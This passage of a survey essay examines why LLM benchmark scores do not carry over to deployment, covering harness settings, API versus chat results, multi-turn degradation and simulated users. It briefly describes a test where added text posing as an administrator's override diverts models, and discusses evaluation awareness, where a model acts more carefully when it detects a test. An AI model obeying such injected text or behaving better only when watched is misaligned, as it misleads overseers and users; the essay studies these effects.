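All four models collapsed under conflicting instructions, though o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash did so only at the highest level, where the added text is written to look like an administrator's override. Only the answer to the original problem counts as correct. In a product, operators may want the model to follow some such instructions, so failing this test is less clearly a fault than getting a sum wrong after the problem is paraphrased.

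On this evidence, stronger models mostly no longer make mistakes because of how a school arithmetic problem is worded. However, Golsefid tested only arithmetic and included no models from 2026. Golsefid also relied partly on language models to check the variants, and recommends comparing a sample of the models' judgments with human ones.

Changing the numbers in a problem is a different test, because the right answer changes too. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, built a program that recalculates it. One of their examples is a GSM8K problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The program works as follows:

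1. A language model extracts a formula from the problem, here 48 + 48/2, and the program checks that it gives the published answer, 72.
2. The model notes which numbers may change and under what limits. A number of friends, for instance, must stay whole.
3. The model proposes new values, here 30 friends and a fifth as many clips, and the program computes the new answer, 30 + 30/5 = 36.
4. The model lists every phrase that has to change, and the program makes only those edits.

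Barker and colleagues started with problems that GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, had solved in their original form. After further checks, they kept 732 of the 1,885 from GSM8K. On these, GPT-OSS's score fell by 12.2 points, DeepSeek-R1's by 19.4 and Gemma4's by 25.8. On MAWPS and MultiArith, two collections of shorter and more regular problems, no model's score fell by more than 3.4 points.

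The larger GSM8K drops are too high. Barker and colleagues measure every drop from 100%, but only GPT-OSS had solved the original versions of all 732 retained problems. Of the 2,000 original problems they tried, GPT-OSS solved 1,885, DeepSeek-R1 1,659 and Gemma4 1,627. Even if GPT-OSS solved every problem the other two did, DeepSeek-R1 would have started from 88% on those 1,885 problems and Gemma4 from 86%. If the retained problems are typical of the 1,885, the real drops are at most about 7 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 12 for Gemma4.

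The figure for GPT-OSS is probably too high as well. A problem that the model solves nine times out of ten will usually be selected, and the model will then fail it one time in ten whatever the numbers are. Barker and colleagues also note that some outputs were cut off or hard to parse, which would count as wrong answers. Some sensitivity to the numbers probably remains after accounting for these effects, but it looks closer to several points than to a quarter of the score.

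### The same questions in 26 harnesses

Biderman and colleagues' example of a score that depended on the harness involved only two question formats. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) tested 12 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, in 26 settings, using 3,679 multiple-choice questions from four established benchmarks. Twenty-four settings used generation, in which the model writes a reply and the harness looks for the chosen option in it. These settings combined six orders of the four options with four prompt formats that differed in labels and wording. The other two used likelihood scoring, in which the harness calculates the probability the model assigns to the text of each option, adjusts for length and takes the most probable one.

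Parupudi chose only settings that an evaluator might reasonably use. The best model in the reference setting, gemma4-31b, scored 31% in one setting and 89% in another. Every model's score varied by more than 18 points across the settings.

Four of the 12 models came first in at least one setting. With generation, gemma4-31b won 16 settings by a median of 181.5 questions, and qwen3-14b won eight by a median of 98.5. The winner depended largely on the option labels. With digits, qwen3-14b won in all six orders, but when Parupudi replaced the digits with letters and changed nothing else, gemma4-31b won in all six. The other two winners each won one of the likelihood settings, llama3.3-70b by one question and mixtral-8x7b, which had placed 11th in the reference setting, by three. An evaluator who considers likelihood scoring unsuitable for chat models is therefore left with two possible winners.

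Parupudi then looked at which questions separate the models. A question is stable for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 settings or wrong in all 26, and unstable otherwise. For each pair of neighbours in the reference ranking, Parupudi measured how much of the accuracy gap came from questions that were unstable for at least one of the two models. These questions accounted for 95.7% of the gap on average. On the questions that were stable for both models, five of the 11 pairs had identical results, four differed on one question, and two had differences that cancelled out.

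The 95.7% is weak evidence that the ranking is an artefact, because very few questions are stable. Averaged over the ten pairs that have a gap, only about 154 of the 3,679 questions (4%) are stable for both models. The other 96% of the questions account for 96% of the gap, roughly what one would expect if stability made no difference. Adding more settings could only shrink the stable set. The changes in which model comes first are better evidence because they don't depend on how stability is defined.

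Changing the scoring method, which is how the harness obtains an answer, affected results most. Parupudi varied one kind of setting at a time, kept the rest as in the reference setup, and counted the questions a model got right in every variant. Averaged over the models, this was 60% of the questions when the order of the options varied, 40% when the prompt format varied and 31% when the scoring method varied. Many evaluation protocols fix the order of the options but leave the scoring method open.

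None of this separates a wrong answer from one the harness couldn't read. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found some of these unread answers when they audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. On RedSage-Bench, the original harness stopped each output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the harness cut it off before it answered, and the resulting score didn't measure its knowledge of cybersecurity. Letting the model finish, and removing the reasoning before reading the answer, raised its score by 85.9 points.

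Berriche and colleagues also ran all the benchmarks through one standardized harness, and nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. The harness itself reflects design choices, such as using a judge model to read answers, and they describe it as a diagnostic tool, not a universally correct evaluator.

### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

Leading commercial models depend just as much on the harness when a task takes many steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives every model the same minimal harness to compare providers fairly.

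In July 2026, OpenAI objected that this harness had handicapped its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped text with summaries (called compaction), the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but its argument is relevant to users because it says ChatGPT and its coding product Codex use both settings.

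François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted part of the objection. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that different settings make providers harder to compare, but considers this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

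When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize published results for both arrangements on the same day. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. Astra's best scores on the semi-private games were 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it reasons before acting:

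| Effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Gap in points | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
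| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but at every level the model scores at least 35 points higher with the adapter than with the Standard harness. The score depends heavily on effort with the Standard harness and barely changes with the adapter. Even with no reasoning effort, the model scores higher with the adapter than it does at maximum effort with the Standard harness. The adapter runs also cost less.

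Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% come from different harnesses, though news outlets widely compared them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison. The like-for-like increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Which of Astra's two scores to use depends on the buyer. A buyer who wants to compare providers under equal conditions needs the Standard score. If the buyer's product will preserve the model's reasoning, the adapter's conditions are closer to deployment. The shift term would be negative if that buyer relied on the Standard score, because the model would do better in use than in the test.

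### The API and the chat window

Developers usually test a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets software send it requests directly. Most people use a chat window, where the provider adds a system prompt and other processing. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), a Stanford-based group, compared the two in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They tested seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families on nine benchmarks between March and May 2026, running every query five times.

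They tried to keep everything except the route the same. Each query went into a new chat in a fresh browser profile, with personalization switched off. They disabled tools in ChatGPT and Claude, but Gemini had no way to turn off web search, so they asked it in the prompt not to search. They submitted the same question through both routes within seconds of each other, in case the provider updated the model in between. They scored both sets of answers with the same code.

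All seven systems were more accurate through the API than in the chat window, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The estimated gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. The gap varied far more on individual benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower in the chat window on a test of sycophancy, while some systems scored higher there on some benchmarks.

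The answers were also less consistent in the chat window than through the API. Test-retest agreement, the probability that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong, averaged 94.8% in the chat window and 96.9% through the API.

Wang and colleagues next tried to reproduce the chat window's behaviour through the API by adding system prompts that other people had published for five of the systems. These prompts may be incomplete or out of date. Agreement between runs fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chat window's level, but the accuracy gap barely changed. Its average size, ignoring direction, was 6.5 points before and 6.4 after. These averages are higher than 3.4 because gaps in opposite directions no longer cancel out and the set of comparisons is smaller. Changing how randomly the model picks its words made no significant difference in any of eight experiments, and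 changing the amount of reasoning made one in only one of eight.

Something else must therefore account for most of the gap in accuracy, possibly a difference between the models themselves. Providers don't generally disclose which version answers in the chat window, so Wang and colleagues matched each system to the closest API version they could identify. If a provider runs a different version in its chat product, part of the gap comes from comparing two models. That would change the explanation for the gap, but people using the chat window get the lower accuracy either way.

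The size of the gap may also depend on the choice of questions. Running tens of thousands of questions through a browser is slow, so for six of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues used a shortened version with 858 questions, which earlier researchers had selected from 28,659 for being especially informative. Parupudi found that the questions that best distinguish strong from weak models are also more unstable. The 100 most discriminating questions were unstable for 96% of models on average, compared with 85% for the whole set. Shortened benchmarks may therefore exaggerate the effect of a change in setup. Wang and colleagues also started a new chat for every query, so their study doesn't cover problems that arise over a longer conversation.

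A model may also behave differently when an input looks like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is another difference between the conditions of P and Q in the identity, but none of the comparisons in this section could isolate it. Wang and colleagues, for example, sent benchmark questions through both the API and a chat window, and a model that recognises the questions in one may also recognise them in the other. Measuring the effect requires pairs of inputs that set the same task and differ only in how much they resemble a test. The effect could be especially serious for safety tests, because a model that is more careful when it detects a test will look safer in testing than it is in use.

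### Other subjects and other users

When the subject changes, there are no original questions to compare the new ones with, so it is hard to tell whether the model is weaker or the questions are harder. Recht and colleagues had the same problem with their rebuilt image tests.

Part of the problem can be seen in the benchmark questions, before anyone tests a model. Berriche and colleagues sorted the questions in eight cybersecurity benchmarks by whether they call for knowledge or analysis, using a majority vote of four language models. More than 95% of the questions tested knowledge in four of the benchmarks and analysis in AthenaBench. A company that uses RedSage-Bench scores to choose a model for analysing vulnerability reports is relying on a test of recall.

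Benchmarks also tend to contain only answerable questions, while users also ask unanswerable ones. Models handled these unevenly in Golsefid's seventh alteration. When a problem left out a necessary number, the four models detected the omission in 92% to 95% of cases. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, the three larger models detected it in only 7% to 8% of cases, and otherwise mostly did the arithmetic and returned a number. Phi4-mini, the weakest at arithmetic, detected it in 47%. The stronger models' robustness to paraphrase evidently did not protect them from this failure.

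Strictly speaking, this last result combines two terms of the identity, because the grader changed along with the inputs. A judge model scored the unanswerable questions using a rubric, while answers to the other questions had to match the correct number exactly.

Robustness measured on one set of problems may not carry over to another. In Barker and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of change in the numbers lowered GPT-OSS's score by 12.2 points on GSM8K but did not lower it on MultiArith. Robustness may not carry over between groups of users either. Spelling mistakes that did not affect o4-mini sharply lowered phi4-mini's performance, so people who type quickly or write in a second language could run into a weakness that other users of the same model never notice.

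### Does the ranking survive?

A common reply is that a buyer needs to know which model is best, not its exact score. If new conditions lower every model's score in a regular way, the old ranking is still useful. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because plotting models' scores under the new conditions against their old scores gives roughly a straight line. The image classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested followed this pattern closely.

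Model rankings hold up well when the questions are reworded. In Xiao and Cheng's study of 47 models, paraphrasing the questions barely changed the ranking. Barker and colleagues' three models kept their order on all three sets of problems after the numbers changed, and Golsefid's four models kept theirs through the first four levels of severity. Those two samples are small, but their results agree with Xiao and Cheng's.

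Changing the setup, by contrast, can considerably reorder the models. Across Parupudi's settings, the average Kendall's tau between the reference ranking and the others was 0.42, so a change of setting reversed about 29% of the pairs of models on average. The lowest value was −0.09, no better than shuffling the models. Wang and colleagues compared the API and chat rankings using Spearman's correlation, another measure on which 1 means identical order, and got an average of 0.52 over the nine benchmarks. These correlations are rough because each is based on only seven systems.

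Paraphrasing a question probably makes it slightly harder for most models, whereas a test harness can work well for one model and badly for another, so its effects don't follow a common trend. Cutting off output at the first line break ruined Qwen3.6's score because that model puts its reasoning first. Replacing letters with digits improved qwen3-14b's result relative to gemma4-31b's.

Rankings are somewhat more likely to hold when the gaps between models are large. In Wang and colleagues' study, scores on a test of factual knowledge ranged from about 12% to 63%, and the two rankings correlated at 0.96. On MMLU, where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was 0.11. But leads of similar size can differ in how well they hold. Among Parupudi's models, qwen3-32b led qwen3-4b by 5.2 points in the reference setting and fell behind it in only one of the 26 settings.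 gemma4-31b led llama3.3-70b by 4.8 points, but that lead disappeared in eight.

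## Which failures appear only in interaction?

An interaction failure arises because later inputs depend on the model's earlier outputs. For example, a user might ask for a weekend plan but mention the budget only in the third message, after the model has recommended an expensive hotel. If the model then keeps the hotel and cuts the meals to fit the budget, the failure is partly due to its first answer. It might not have suggested that hotel if the user had stated the budget at the start.

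This dependence makes interaction more than another change of inputs. When a test gives each model a single message, the evaluator can choose all the messages in advance and send the same ones to every model. In a conversation, the user's message at turn t is a response to everything before it:

u_t = U(g, u_1, a_1, …, u_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

The user's messages are u, the model's answers are a, g is the user's goal, and U is the way the user reacts. A different model gives a different first answer, a_1, which leads to a different next message, u_2, and the conversations diverge from there. The deployment distribution Q in the identity therefore differs for each model, which is the difficulty Li raised about comparing two models in one product. A fixed set of prompts can't sample from Q, because most of its inputs don't exist until a particular model has answered. An evaluator can hold only g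 and U constant, so the test needs a user, either a person or a program that imitates one.

Replaying recorded conversations doesn't solve this problem. The user's later messages in a recording respond to what the recorded model said, and they may make no sense after another model's answer. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a simulated conversation or a misleading hint to existing benchmark questions. Across nine models, performance fell considerably on three of the four benchmarks tested. This method measures how much the context around a question can sway a model. But the question stays the same whatever the model has said, so an early mistake can't make the task harder.

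### One request in several messages

The best-known experiment on this problem compares the same task in one message and in several. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into parts. In one school arithmetic problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Four more parts supply the rest, one fact at a time. A simulated conversation then runs as follows:

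1. A user simulator, here the small model GPT-4o-mini with the whole instruction in front of it, sends the first part.
2. The tested model replies however it likes. If the reply contains an attempt at a full answer, the software extracts and scores it.
3. If the answer is right, the conversation ends. Otherwise the simulator picks the part that fits best at that point, rewords it and sends it.
4. The conversation also ends when no parts are left.

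The tasks were writing code, database queries and commands for other software, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarizing documents. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each of three conditions. The first gave the original instruction whole, the second gave it split into reworded parts as a bulleted list in a single message, and the third revealed those parts over several turns. The list was the control, because the models would have done badly on it too if splitting and rewording had lost information. They kept 95.1% of their original performance on the list.

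When models received an instruction in parts, one at a time, their performance was on average 39% lower in relative terms than when they received it whole. The drop ranged from 34% to 50% among the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest at the time, fell from 97.3 to 43.8 on database queries and from 90.2 to 64.3 on arithmetic. Performance fell even though the scoring favoured the split condition, where a model could make several attempts and needed only one to be right.

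Laban and colleagues divided the drop into two components, using the scores S from repeated runs of the same instruction:

A = 90th percentile of S

U = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Laban and colleagues call A aptitude, an estimate of what the model achieves in its best runs, and U unreliability, the gap between its best and worst runs. When the instruction was split instead of given whole, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs on the same split instruction were about 50 points apart. They conclude that the models keep most of their ability and mainly lose reliability.

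The definitions make that conclusion more likely. Four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail, with a score of 0 or 100. A model that solves such a task in three of ten runs averages 30, but its 10th percentile is 0 and its 90th percentile, which is the measure of aptitude, is 100. Aptitude on these tasks falls only when a model fails nearly every time. The small drop in aptitude therefore shows that models could still solve most tasks in a lucky run, but not that their skill is intact.

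Making the models less random didn't solve the problem. When GPT-4o received the whole instruction at once, setting its randomness to the minimum cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points. When the instruction was split, its unreliability stayed at around 30 points, even with the simulated user's randomness also set to the minimum. Splitting the instruction into fewer parts didn't help much either. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions and two models, both models became unreliable with as few as two parts.

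According to Laban and colleagues, the models tend to propose a complete answer too early, filling the gaps with guesses, and then rely on that answer when new facts arrive. One of their follow-up tests allows a rough check of this explanation. They added a final message restating all the parts, which gave the model the same information as the single-message list but kept the earlier conversation in view. GPT-4o scored 90.9 with the list, 59.1 with the split instruction and 76.6 with the restatement, which recovered about half the loss. The remaining 14 points are hard to attribute to missing information, and the model's own earlier answers are a likely cause. A product could instead repeat all the earlier parts in every message, since this doesn't require knowing which message is the last, but doing so raised the score only to 65.3.

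Researchers disagree over whose failure this is. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the model hasn't lost any capability and that user and model misunderstand each other about what the user wants. They report that a method for reducing this misunderstanding significantly reduces the loss across a range of models. The example of Jay partly supports their view, since nothing in the first message indicates that more facts will follow. But if misunderstanding explained the whole loss, a message that states the complete request should restore the full score, and for GPT-4o it didn't.

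### When the system also searches

Many products search a collection of documents and pass what they find to the model, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. An incomplete message can then harm the answer in two ways, because it gives the model too little information and is also a poor search query. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (Handa and Azad, September 2026) applied the same splitting method to 750 questions that require combining several facts. It tested ten models in 1.5 million simulated conversations, with seven retrieval methods and without retrieval. The score was F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

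With retrieval, F1 fell by 11.7% on average when the system searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest. Without retrieval, it fell by 17%. The strongest runs stayed relatively stable while unreliability rose by 47%, so the drop came mainly from the worst runs, as in the earlier experiment. A buyer who tries such a system once or twice could easily see only good runs.

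Handa and Azad distinguish two causes of failure. Sometimes performance falls when the question is rewritten as a list of conversational clues, even in a single message, because the new wording retrieves worse documents. Other times, the search finds the right documents during the conversation, but the model fails to combine them. Repeating the earlier clues nearly closed the gap for a group of retrieval methods that prepare their queries in the same way. Repetition worked less well for Laban and colleagues, who tested it without retrieval.

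They also stress that HippoRAG2, the best retrieval method on complete questions, lost the most points, 6.8 out of 50.6. That is 13% of its score, though, while the keyword search BM25 lost 18%. A system with a strong single-message score can still lose points in interaction, but these results don't show that stronger systems are more fragile.

### Succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether a system fails occasionally on every task or always on the same few. The benchmark tau-bench reports a measure that distinguishes these cases. Its tasks are customer-service requests, such as changing a flight or returning an order, which an agent handles by talking to a simulated user and editing a database. A task counts as solved only if the final database matches the single expected state and the agent's replies contain all the required information (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and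 colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*).

The measure is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k separate attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If the attempts are independent, and p_i is the chance of success on task i of T, then

pass^k = (1/T) · Σ p_i^k

Suppose one agent succeeds at every task with probability 0.8. Its pass^8 is 0.8^8, or about 0.17. A second agent always succeeds at half the tasks and succeeds at the other half with probability 0.6. Its mean success rate is also 0.8, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.6^8)/2, or about 0.51. A company could give the second agent the tasks it always solves and leave the rest to staff, but it could not trust the first agent to succeed every time at any task.

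The exact value of p_i is unknown, but an evaluator who runs a task n times and sees c successes can estimate p_i^k as C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Measuring pass^8 therefore takes at least eight runs of every task. The name pass^k resembles pass@k, a measure often reported by coding benchmarks, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a success rate of 0.8, pass@8 is practically 1.

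### Coding with a demanding user

Leading models of 2026 also do worse when a user reveals the task gradually. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, June 2026) takes 75 software tasks from three existing benchmarks and replaces the full specification with a simulated developer. Many earlier simulated users could only send messages, but this one can also read the agent's files and inspect its changes. It starts with a brief, vague request, then examines each version of the program and adds requirements one at a time until it has given them all. It imitates the most common type of user in a large collection of real coding sessions, a senior developer who writes short messages and criticizes details. The same tests score the final program whether the agent gets the full specification at the start or learns the requirements gradually.

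| Model | Solved, single prompt | Solved, interactive | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | −24.0 |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | −23.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | −10.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | −2.5 |

The single-prompt scores come from one run of 75 tasks, and the interactive scores come from two runs. Sonnet 4.6's drop is about two tasks and could be chance, but the drops for Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 are far too large to be chance. Interaction also cost more, rising from $2.78 to $9.84 per task for GPT 5.5.

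To find out how much of this loss depended on the user being demanding, Raghavendra and colleagues substituted a neutral user who supplies the requirements when the agent asks. GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 then both solved 29.3%, compared with 25.3% and 22.7% with the demanding user. Most of their loss therefore occurs even with the neutral user.

GPT 5.5 labelled the causes in 287 failed runs, with more than one label allowed per run. About a third of the labels marked technical mistakes, which can also happen with a single prompt. Another third marked requirements that the user had stated in an earlier turn but the agent never implemented. About 12% marked requirements that the simulated user never passed on, so the simulator caused some of the failures that the benchmark counts against the agent.

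### Members of the public with medical questions

In the studies described so far, the users were programs. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized study with human users. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

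The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to four groups. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios as if experiencing the symptoms, choosing a course of action and listing the medical conditions behind that choice. Each group produced 600 responses. For comparison, the researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models.

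| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant lists one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

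The models didn't help the participants. The control group, which worked without a model, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, a statistically significant difference. Participants with and without a model did about equally well at choosing a course of action. Participants in all groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

Part of the gap between models answering alone and people using them may come from the scoring. A list of conditions counts as correct if any entry matches the doctors' list, so a longer list is more likely to be correct. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model answering alone may have named more. The scoring can't explain why people with a model did worse than the control group, unless the control group wrote longer lists.

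The models mentioned a relevant condition 18 to 32 percentage points less often when talking to a participant than when given the scenario directly, which suggests that participants weren't giving them all the facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read in detail, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and the participant supplied more later in only seven of those. The models also made errors. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

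The second loss, of at least 31 points, came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

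Bean and colleagues also checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. The first used 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users answered the matching scenario correctly.

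For the second test, the researchers replaced the participants with a language model told to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than people did. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. When a scenario was easier for simulated patients, people were only slightly more likely to choose the right course of action and no more likely to name a relevant condition. With ten scenarios per model, these estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest relationship between simulated and human performance, but they give no reason to replace human participants with simulated ones.

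*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's first account and a well-formulated case. Doctors close this gap by asking questions. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and interviewing the patient matched the finally accepted diagnosis in 66 cases. Exam questions present a case that is already well formulated, so exam scores don't measure whether a model can close the gap itself.

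The study's participants were paid volunteers playing a role and were not ill. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, so all three models are about two years old. Newer models might ask better questions and communicate more clearly, but nobody appears to have published a replication with members of the public and models from 2025 or 2026. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) comes closest, but it follows up a different study. It presented the same kind of cases to newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both as exam-style questions and as messages in a patient's style, and it attributes part of the failures in the study it follows up to the exam format. No patients took part, so it can't show whether real people would have included the necessary facts.

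### What existing benchmarks score

A benchmark can catch such breakdowns only if it scores the exchange itself, and few do. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) reports an audit of 16 benchmarks. Two trained coders from outside the research team read each benchmark's documentation and rated how fully it measures eight features of interaction, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured). The features include clarifying vague requests, remembering what a user said and repairing misunderstandings. The coders' agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.87, but only 0.58 on clarifying vague requests, the feature closest to the failures in the medical study.

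None of the 16 benchmarks scores whether an answer helps the user check it, for instance by citing sources or pointing out uncertainty. Participants who could barely tell a model's good suggestions from its bad ones needed this kind of help. Four of the benchmarks do test interaction. CURATe tests whether a model remembers safety-critical facts about a user, and Rifts tests whether it asks for clarification at the right moment. Common Ground covers joint work over several rounds, and tau-bench covers realistic service procedures.

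A benchmark based on real conversations doesn't necessarily test interaction. Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard later renamed LMArena, received partial credit for four of the eight features. ArenaHard, which uses prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, received partial credit for one.

A product's scaffold, meaning the prompt, memory, tools and interface around its model, might make up for some of what the model lacks. A clinic's scaffold could, for instance, ask about medication and allergies before every recommendation. To test whether the same scaffold works with different models, Vishwarupe and colleagues collected 180 transcripts from three leading models with four scaffolds, ranging from a plain chatbot to a prompt that explicitly asks for help in checking the answer. That prompt raised one model to the top score for helping users verify answers but had no measurable effect on another. Each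 combination had only 15 transcripts if they were evenly divided, but the contrast is stark enough to show that a scaffold has to be tested again with each model.

### Can a simulated user stand in for a person?

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so most interactive benchmarks use simulated users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people complete all 165 tau-bench tasks with the usual agent and compared them with 31 simulated users. The people's writing varied more, and they were less cooperative. They gave their information in pieces, while the simulators tended to give it all early. They also objected to the agent's errors instead of quietly changing course as the simulators did. Zhou and colleagues say the simulators create an "easy mode" in which agents succeed more often than they do with people.

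They measured each kind of behaviour with a similarity score:

Dice = 100 · 2·min(M, H)/(M + H)

M is how often the simulator does something, and H is how often people do it. If people thank the agent in 10% of their messages and the simulator does so in 30%, the score is 100 · 20/40, or 50. The overall index averages four of these behavioural scores, a score for how well the simulator reproduces success rates, and a score for how well it reproduces people's ratings of the agent. Separate groups of people score 92.7 on this index when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users, and four models trained specifically for this scored between 47 and 67.

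The same data provide the best argument for simulated users. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and compared the agent's success rates within each. The rates differed by 8.1 points on average between two groups of people, and by 9.6 between people and GPT-4o as a simulated user. GPT-4o came this close even though its writing style was among the least human of the simulators, scoring 31.5 against people's 87.4. An evaluator who only wants an approximate success rate on routine service tasks may not need a simulator that sounds human.

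But that rate also depends on which model simulates the user. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on tau-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulated user. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so two companies could report success rates about nine points apart for the same agent.

Seshadri and colleagues also compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 of the tasks. They had sorted these tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants on tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. They conclude that simulation underestimates agents on hard tasks and overestimates them on moderate ones. The underestimate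 is partly an effect of the sorting. An agent with a true success rate of 20% fails five runs in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks were in the hardest group by chance and would have looked easier in new simulated runs too. Sorting less readily explains the drop from 60% to 39.0% on the moderate tasks.

Differences between groups of users are more troubling for anyone who relies on simulation. Seshadri and colleagues picked three tasks at each level of simulated success from 0% to 100%, so the simulated rate on the 18 tasks averages 50%. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of cases with White American speakers of Standard American English, but in 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and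 over, although the AAVE group had only 22 participants of that age. If a company checked its simulated scores with a small study of people who all spoke Standard American English, it would find almost nothing to correct.

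## When does the grader reward the wrong thing?

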